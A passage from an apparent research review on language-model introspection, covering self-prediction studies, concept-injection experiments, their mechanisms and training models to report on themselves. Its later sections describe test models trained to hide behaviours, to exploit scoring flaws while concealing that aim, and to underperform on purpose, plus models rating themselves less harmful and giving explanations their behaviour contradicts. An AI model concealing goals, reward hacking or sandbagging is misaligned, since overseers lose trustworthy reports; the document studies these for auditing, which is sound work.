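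The researchers found no evidence that models know themselves better than an outsider could. On 294 pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, models' replies matched their own probabilities only weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.25, and matched the probabilities of very similar models about as well. After accounting for how similar the models were, the researchers found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

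In a second experiment, models were asked which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were ordinary articles, and others were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words. The nonsense had no correct continuation, so models couldn't match one another just by being right. Again, a model's replies had no special connection to its own probabilities.

This null result has limited bearing on self-reports because the questions were about English, not about the model. A person can say which of two sentences is better English without considering which they would be more likely to say. The researchers also did not train the models, and they concede that larger commercial models might do better.

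The objection to the earlier experiment is still a good one, since GPT-4o isn't a near-copy of Llama. A near-copy with the same training might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. That would weaken the claim that Llama introspects, but if only near-copies can match its predictions about itself, those predictions are still informative to anyone who doesn't have a near-copy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar middle position. It accepts that language models model themselves better than they model others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, not to any awareness of their own processing.

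### Newer tests with and without a fair outsider

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest recent claim of privileged access. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, requires no special training. The model predicts a particular word of its own answer, or what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. It also tries to recognize which of several wordings of a question led to one of its answers, and writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. On average, models scored higher on themselves than other models scored on them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

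Naphade and colleagues chose tasks without a standard answer, so that models couldn't succeed just by knowing the right one. But they didn't train the outsiders on the target's behavior, so the outsiders may have done worse because they had less information. They also didn't control for how similar the models were to the target. In the clue game, a copy of the model is likely to associate the same words with each clue, which would give it an advantage over the outsiders.

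They also report that GPT-5.2 could predict the outcome of its own reasoning. They compared three sets of probabilities for its choices in the dilemmas: those it gave immediately, those it gave after reasoning, and those it gave when asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. However, they did not compare these predictions with an outsider's. Asking for a prediction may also have made GPT-5.2 consider the dilemma more carefully, which would improve its answer without requiring any self-knowledge. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3 32B, supports this explanation. When asked for a prediction, Qwen spread its attention over more of the text, which they conjecture leads to a more careful analysis.

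*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gave outsiders a much better chance to predict a model's behavior. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine behavioral evaluations. One measured, for each subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Each model saw the exact test questions and predicted how often it would show the behavior being tested. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' real behavior. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35, although averaging also cancels out some random errors.

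Another comparison used records of past behavior. A model that saw its own record on some parts of an evaluation predicted its behavior on the other parts with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached 0.28. On some evaluations the models behaved nearly alike, so their failure to beat outsiders there means little. But on tests of whether AI agents keep to a company's rules, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model. The models still had no clear advantage on those tests, though they saw only the opening of each long interaction, which made any prediction difficult.

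In these tests, what models said about themselves was no more accurate than what they said about AI agents in general. Models also consistently predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues. Their models were trained extensively to predict their own behavior and had to predict a feature of one short answer, which a model might be able to compute before replying. Simulating how often it gives way across hundreds of conversations would be much harder.

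### Answers that are already in the prompt

The outsider can be a classifier much simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues used such classifiers to re-examine experiments in which models predicted facts about their own activations. In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues took sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and sorted them into two groups according to a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's activations when it read them. They then showed Llama some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Llama often succeeded, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

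Singh and colleagues found that, for one way of sorting the sentences, a classifier that saw only the initial encoding of the words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the models. They found something similar in an experiment on conflicting beliefs, where a model that normally names Paris as the capital of France was given a text claiming that it is Rome. The labels recorded how strongly the model's activations favored each city. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" matched or beat the models. For one set of labels, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent.

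The models in the original experiments may therefore have worked out the labels from the prompt. The classifiers' success doesn't prove that they did, since a model that could read its own activations would also do well. Singh and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by defining the groups with scrambled labels, so that the pattern in the activations no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the larger group. That is evidence against special access, though an arbitrary pattern may simply be hard to learn from a limited number of examples.

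Ferrara's masked-introspection experiments avoid this difficulty, because the prompt doesn't reveal whether anyone has altered the model's activations. None of the eight open models could detect the changes. In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from two of the models, their answers identified the altered run 50.07 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ferrara calculates that the true advantage over guessing is very probably less than 0.15 percentage points.

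Ferrara rules out two possible explanations for this result, that the alteration left nothing for the model to report and that the test couldn't detect a correct report. A simple classifier that read the activations recognized altered runs 95.8 percent of the time in one model and 75 percent in the other. A copy of one model trained specifically to report such changes was right in all 200 test trials. In this experiment, an outsider with access to the activations could learn far more than one who asked the model.

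However, the models had at most 15 billion parameters, Ferrara made most of the alterations at a single layer, and the alterations didn't correspond to concepts that a model could name. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Claude Opus 4.1's ability to name an injected concept in about a fifth of trials. Ferrara's text-only outsider was also the weakest of the three in the original plan, an untrained copy of the same model. That doesn't matter when the models' reports are no better than chance, but a positive result would have needed a stronger outsider.

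### Predicting an answer and knowing the reason

A model could predict its own answers perfectly without knowing how it reaches them. Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly say that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 by working out the sum, and still say it carried the 1 when it hadn't. If models predict themselves by self-simulation, they get the result but no description of the steps. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but self-simulation doesn't require a model to represent anything about its own states.

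Predicting what would change an answer comes closer to knowing the reason for it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake Gemma 3 27B made about a short piece of code that defined a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" had misled it: Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A model that could predict the effect of renaming them would know something about why it went wrong, although not which internal steps were involved.

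Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits on their own behavior and on each other's. For both models, the outsider's predictions were as good as the model's own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also had a Llama and a Qwen model explain each other and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. But Li and colleagues, in earlier work with the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues, did find a self-explanation advantage when the edit removed a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but suggest that the effect may be fragile or that models may need more training before it appears across such varied questions.

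The best evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave an observer, itself a language model, another model's answer to a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease. The observer then predicted that model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the model's explanation and once without. They scored the explanation by how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

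gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the observer's errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 70 to 80 percent is a gain of one third. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The gain fell in all five families they tested, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

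Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small, because outsiders' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit of the model's own. The outsiders were explaining their own matching answers and hadn't seen any of the model's, so they might have closed the gap if they had studied its behavior. The experiment also didn't test outsiders nearly identical to the model. Even if explanations help on average, one can still misstate the reason in a particular case. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

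### A comparison that would settle the question

A better experiment would start by giving the model and the outsiders the same record of the model's behavior, the same training and the same prompts. *The Quine Test* (2026) shows why this matters. It tested written descriptions of a model by giving them to that model and checking whether it still made the same choices. When the model and another model each wrote a description from the same 90 of the first model's choices, the descriptions scored 0.781 and 0.771, so who wrote them made almost no difference. The first model's separate description of itself scored 0.904, and comparing that only with the other model's 0.771 would have suggested self-knowledge.

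Giving the model and the outsiders the same information isn't enough by itself, however. A model limited to a record can't use anything else it may know about itself, which is what the experiment is meant to detect. The model should therefore be free to use its own activations, and the outsiders should include both a stronger model and a near-twin.

The questions should concern how the model reached an answer, as in the test that suppressed one of its two paths for adding 36 and 59. If researchers kept only the cases in which it still answered 95, an outsider that saw only the prompt and the answer couldn't detect the change. If the model's explanations reflected the change and the near-twin's didn't, similarity between the two models couldn't account for the difference. Researchers could then look inside the model for computation that it uses both to decide and to report, as *Identifying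 Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes.

Studies comparing a model's self-reports with an outsider's predictions should also test whether someone who already has the best outsider's account becomes more accurate after reading the model's own. How much weight a self-report deserves depends on that improvement. Measuring only which predictor is right more often can miss it, because two equally accurate predictors can make different mistakes, and a reader would then do better with both.

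## Do reports depend on the internal states they describe?

Testing whether a report depends on an internal state is hard when nobody knows which state the model was in. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers create the state themselves.

### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first made an activation pattern for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, to remove whatever all such requests have in common:

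v<sub>bread</sub> = a<sub>bread</sub> − average of a<sub>other words</sub>

To inject the concept, he added a multiple of this pattern at the same layer while the model was processing a different text:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activations without the injection, h′ is its activations with the injection, and α is the injection's strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

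The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept. It also had to claim detection before mentioning the concept, since a model that has already written an odd word could notice it by reading its own text. In one reply that failed this last requirement, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was wrong.

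Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better or worse. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It usually detected nothing when the injection was weak, and when the injection was very strong, the concept dominated the reply. Sometimes a concept affected the reply without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model replied that it did not detect a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

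Even when the model correctly identifies an injected concept, most of its reply is unverified. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept but also wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly and that the thought felt artificially placed. The experiment confirms only that there was an injection and that it concerned constellations. Lindsey warns that the model may have confabulated the rest, probably influenced by the prompt, which had already told it about injected thoughts.

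He also checked whether the injection merely made models hallucinate that they had read the word. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models he tested did both correctly much more often than chance, so they could distinguish the injected concept from the text.

### The "bread" test

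In another test, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. He showed it a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. But when he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

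Injecting "bread" after the word had appeared didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting a different word. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations before the reply. This is the closest these injection experiments come to a report about reasoning, because the model has to judge how one of its own words came about.

The test also shows that a grounded report can be false. The model's answer depended on an earlier internal state, but it was false because Lindsey, not the model, had written "bread". The model may have been checking whether the word fitted its earlier activations instead of remembering a choice. That method would usually give the right answer. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, which was different from the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Different mechanisms probably support the two abilities, so success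 at one is weak evidence for the other.

### A bias toward "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and it didn't say yes more often. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, and claiming a detection would allow it to do so. Lindsey tried another version of the prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials.

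A much smaller model failed the first of these checks. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO" when asked about an injection. Without an injection, NO led by 3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the balance toward YES by 3.19. Measured against its usual preference for NO, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3 percent accuracy, but the same injection produced a shift of 3.22 on unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The two shifts were nearly identical at every layer and strength tested. Even the strongest injection left NO slightly ahead on average, so the model would typically still have denied the injection.

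Plain factual questions may be too easy to reveal a bias toward yes in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3 235B, a large open model, questions that resembled the injection question more closely. At many layers, an injection made Qwen say that *another* model had been injected as often as it said so of itself. This looks like a bias toward yes that appears only with this kind of prompt, so their later experiments used layers where the two rates differed. Even at one of those layers, with a strong injection, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so bias doesn't explain everything, but it could account for a good part of the raw detection rate.

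Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested for bias in another way. If an injection works only by pushing a model toward answering yes, the opposite injection should push it away from yes. They chose 1,000 pairs of concepts that Google's Gemma 3 27B often detected. For each pair, they injected the difference between the two concepts, first in one direction and then in the other. For 23 percent of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions, which a simple push toward yes can't explain.

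### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues then asked Llama questions that a bias toward yes couldn't help it answer. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. At the best setting, Llama was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it identified the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Llama could therefore report quite detailed information about an injection, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question had shown no sign of detection.

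Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after about the tenth of Llama's 32 layers. Hahami and colleagues found that after an injection at an early layer, all 32 attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) at the next layer shifted their attention toward the altered sentence. The right answer formed gradually over many layers after that, so a late injection leaves too few layers for it to form. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses its ordinary text-processing mechanisms and has no special circuit for introspection.

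This task may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 32B on nine sentences at several stages of its pretraining. They also trained a simple probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, no better than guessing. By the end, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

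Even on an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent when the researchers trained the probe on shuffled labels. So an injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network is trained, and training can teach a model to report this trace without teaching it to report anything else about its computation.

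Rubin and colleagues used large injections, four times the typical size of the activations, and chose the setting after trying many others. When they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent. The correct answers are still grounded, because they depend on the injection and the text gives no clue to them. But a model could identify an injection without knowing how its own reasoning works.

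### Detection without content

A model may detect that something has happened inside it without detecting what. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 different concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection 54 percent of the time at the best layer for detection, but its average rate of identifying the concept correctly was no higher than 14 percent at any layer. If Qwen had faintly detected the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concepts, but 75 percent of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

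When Qwen named the right concept, it seems to have detected a disturbance first, and the continuing injection then pushed it toward words about the concept. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at the latest layer tested. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at the later layers.

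The 20 percent success rate of Opus 4 and 4.1 could include cases in which the model detected only a disturbance, then named the concept because the injection was pushing it to. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study did something similar when they filled in an explanation afterwards.

Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B uses largely separate mechanisms to detect an injected concept and to identify it. The model detected injections best when they were made in the middle layers. To test identification alone, the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model then named the concept more reliably when the injection was made in later layers.

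### Oddities in the prompt

Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect anything unusual, wherever it comes from. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often claimed to detect an injected thought when the prompt had merely told them that they were obsessed with a topic. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention, whether or not there had been one.

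Not every oddity has this effect. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's standard acknowledgment of the instructions, "Ok.", with a stray word such as "Bread." They injected nothing, and neither of their models reported an injection. They used different models from Singh and colleagues, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, a prompt that tells a model to relate everything to one topic probably changes its internal state much more than a stray word does, and that change may cause the reports.

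If so, the models' mistake was about where the change came from. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. Someone with a tune stuck in their head can report the tune correctly without knowing where they heard it. But a person who asks a model how it reached an answer wants to know the causes, which these models get wrong.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

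Other experiments suggest that written answers can understate what a model could report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the prewritten first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it. The model therefore couldn't infer the injection from its own strange replies and could only use what remained in the stored activations from the first exchange.

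At first the model seemed to detect nothing. The probability that it would answer yes was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a language model can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. That probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. An injection now made a yes about 50 times as likely, up from 1.5 times before the document was added.

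They also used the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and computes which word the model would choose if it stopped there. Some layers after the injection, "yes" became much more likely. The difference was largest around layer 60 of 64 and fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their two models, even in trials where the written answer was no.

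The information included something about which concept had been injected. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer, it identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". This seems to contradict the finding that models detect injections but not their content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The model identified concepts best under a prompt that left it unable to tell whether anything had been injected, so here too a model can identify a concept without being able to detect the injection.

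The document also didn't work simply by informing the model. When researchers asked a vaguer question, whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", the model did best when the document was meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that researchers had changed its weights instead of its activations worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent.

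Some of the effect may also come from the model's uncertainty about the answer. Injections hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions, but on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they raised the probability of a yes by up to 26 percentage points. Under some prompts, this increase was larger than the increase for the question about injection.

This sensitivity to prompts helps explain why attempts to repeat the original result disagree. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found little detection in that model when they asked directly, but its accuracy rose from 55 percent to between 79 and 94 percent when they added any document.

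Results also depend on what counts as success. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result under a strict criterion. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected injections in up to 32 percent of its coherent replies, but correctly named the concept in no more than 13 percent. The post's author suspects that Anthropic gave Claude's assistant character an ability that Llama's lacks. That may be true of the ability to name concepts, but models from at least three other companies have shown some ability to detect injections.

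### How a model comes to say "no"

Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism that determines whether Gemma 3 27B reports that a concept has been injected. Some of the model's features, which they call gates, favor the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to general features of text, such as interjections.

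They tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but set the gates back to their usual levels, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the levels they have after an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25 percent of the time. These false reports are good evidence that the gates help cause the model's reports. Zou and colleagues also found a two-stage arrangement in the smaller models they studied.

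This mechanism comes from post-training. Before it, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues followed an OLMo model through each stage and found that it still couldn't tell the difference after learning to imitate example conversations, but could after preference optimization. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, however, an OLMo model could find an altered sentence before any post-training. Answering yes or no differs from finding the sentence because the model also has to learn when a yes is warranted.

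Post-training also seems to suppress some correct reports. Macar and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. A model may therefore deny noticing anything because it has learned to avoid claiming inner states.

The circuit makes the case for grounding much stronger because it connects the injection to the report step by step. It also does more than detect overly large activations, since the size of the injected pattern didn't explain which concepts Gemma detected. But a default "no" that enough evidence can switch off doesn't show that the model represents its own state *as* a state, which stricter definitions of introspection require.

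### From an implanted concept to a solved problem

The circuit in Gemma responds to an injected concept because the concept is out of place. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the two paths it uses are its normal way of adding, so they give a mechanism for detecting disturbances nothing to respond to. Such a mechanism could work very well and still provide no information about how the model did the addition.

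Naming an injected concept requires a model to report only one thing that is active at that moment, whereas explaining how it solved a problem requires it to report several steps and how each led to the next. Haiku might be able to report that "ends in 5" was active without being able to report whether that came from a memorized table or from adding and carrying. Lindsey adds that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in training or ordinary use. A model may therefore be better at reporting states it produces itself, but the injection experiments can't establish this.

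*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* comes closer to reasoning because it studies how models make decisions. Researchers trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with their own preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and very little about its price. The training data contained pairs of machines and the right choice for each pair, but not the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each of five attributes.

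Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had become accurate although nobody had trained the model to give them.

The researchers then asked whether the accurate reports came from the same internal parts as the choices. They built 32 pairs of models, each by teaching one new character's preferences to both the early version and the later one. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two tasks use the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer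 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for the parts that produce its reports to use it. Their results with a smaller Qwen model support this. The model couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Hahami and colleagues likewise found that Llama could locate only injections made early in the network. If ordinary calculations work the same way, models may be unable to describe steps that take place late in the network.

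However, every accurate reporter in this comparison was built from the later version of the model and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so the extra training could explain some of the difference in shared parts. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the test can distinguish the groups on average, but a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are unfaithful. A model with a low score could also be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but don't come from the process they describe.

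Even the best of these reports consist of five numbers about preferences that the researchers designed to be simple. A report of how much noise and price counted in choosing a washing machine is more useful than a report of which word someone implanted, but it leaves out how the model got from two descriptions to a choice.

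## Can training make reports informative?

The model that chose washing machines for Gregor Samsa reported its preferences accurately without being trained to report them. Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves, as Perez and Long proposed, using questions whose answers the researchers could check. Researchers don't need a model's report of something they have already measured, so this training is useful only if the accuracy carries over to things that are harder to measure.

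### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The washing-machine experiment borrowed its design, including the 100 invented characters, from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. Each of an option's five attributes had a random weight between −100 and 100. For Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo, one attribute was ceiling height. Each character always took the option with the higher score:

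score = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>5</sub>a<sub>5</sub>

Here each a is an attribute's value on a common scale, and each w is that attribute's weight. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The weights the models then reported correlated with the weights inferred from their new choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For copies that hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

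The researchers then trained the models in reporting by giving them the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the reports now explained about 55 percent of the variation in the weights, up from a little over a quarter.

The training also helped with characters the models had no special training about, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is the paper's most promising result but also the hardest to interpret, because anyone can make a reasonable guess about what matters in a cereal, which isn't possible with random weights. The training may partly have taught the models to express such guesses on a scale from −100 to 100, in which case another model with the same practice might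 have done as well. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, or whether the skill extends beyond choices of this kind.

A model can learn a preference without learning to report it. When *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the preference training on Qwen3 models of several sizes, all of them learned to choose well, but the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

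### Training a model to describe its own parts

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained separate explainers to answer three kinds of question that come closer to computation. The first explainer described what kind of text activates a given feature inside the model. The second predicted how the model's answer to "Paris is the capital of" would change if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The third predicted how an answer would change if they removed a hint from the prompt. The table shows how often explainers predicted Qwen3 8B's behavior exactly.

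| Explainer | After replacing activations | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

A model also needed less data to learn to describe its own features than another model needed to learn to describe them. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both learned to describe Llama's features, Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final score, depending on the measure, with only 0.8 percent of the training data. Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent of its own, lower, final score with the same share of the data. This matters because good descriptions of features are expensive to produce.

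However, the advantage seems to come from resemblance between the models. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did itself, scoring 77.0 out of 100 compared with 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a way to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble those of the model it describes.

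Each explainer practiced only one kind of question, so the study doesn't show whether learning to answer one kind helps with another. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* lists this as an open problem. Karvonen's group reports some progress in a forum post on training models to predict and explain their behavior in the wild. After practicing on edits to prompts from ordinary conversations, Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B also became better at predicting the effect of removing a hint, a task their training hadn't covered.

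Users are more likely to ask an open question, such as why the model gave a certain answer. The group also trained models to answer open questions. Only the larger model improved noticeably at naming the hint when the hint mattered, with its score rising from 0.59, not far above chance, to 0.68. The larger model's explanations of other behavior helped weak models predict what it would do but made strong models' predictions worse.

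### Describing habits learned in training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to disclose habits that their developers might not know about. They made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as bringing up tidal pools or downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model) that made each variant state its own habit when asked. A further round of training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

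The adapter worked on some models very unlike those it had learned from. AuditBench is a set of 56 test models, each of which has a hidden, worrying behavior and has been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator with access to the adapter named the behavior in one of its ten guesses 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The adapter also worked, though less well, on habits the model had before the adapter's training began. The model described two such habits in 8 and 10 percent of its answers, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the researchers added the same habits afterwards.

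A harder case was a model trained to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers and to conceal that aim. It disclosed 2 of its 52 known habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but even with the adapter it never mentioned the aim that explained them all.

The adapter also often claims that a model has one of the habits it learned to describe when the model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. It reported something of this kind in 33.0 percent of its answers about those models and in 15.8 percent of its answers about similar models that weren't underperforming. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so a reader who gave deliberate underperformance a 10 percent chance should raise that only to about 19 percent after one such answer.

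Even a single fixed pattern, added at one layer of a smaller model, more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already contained the information and needed only a small change to report it. They don't claim that the adapter makes models introspect.

### Small models and injected concepts

Lindsey suggested that light training might help models notice injected concepts, and *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) took up the idea. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 9.6 percent, no better than guessing, to 60.6 percent. The larger models improved less, from 14.4 to 34.7 percent and from 16.8 to 28.3 percent.

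To test transfer, Hahami and colleagues asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a question the models hadn't practiced. They report that training raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 52.2 percent and describe this as generalization. But guessing would give 50 percent, so the model went from worse than guessing to about as good. The two larger models stayed below 50 percent on average. At its most favorable setting, the smallest model went from 49.9 to 100 percent, which suggests that something carried over. But a user who doesn't know an injection's strength or location still couldn't rely on the model's answer.

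Training transfers more easily to new injections of the same kind. The trained model in Ferrara's experiments recognized injections in directions that were not used in training. But a simple classifier could detect them too, so the model only had to learn to put into words a signal that was already easy to find.

### Accurate by the wrong route

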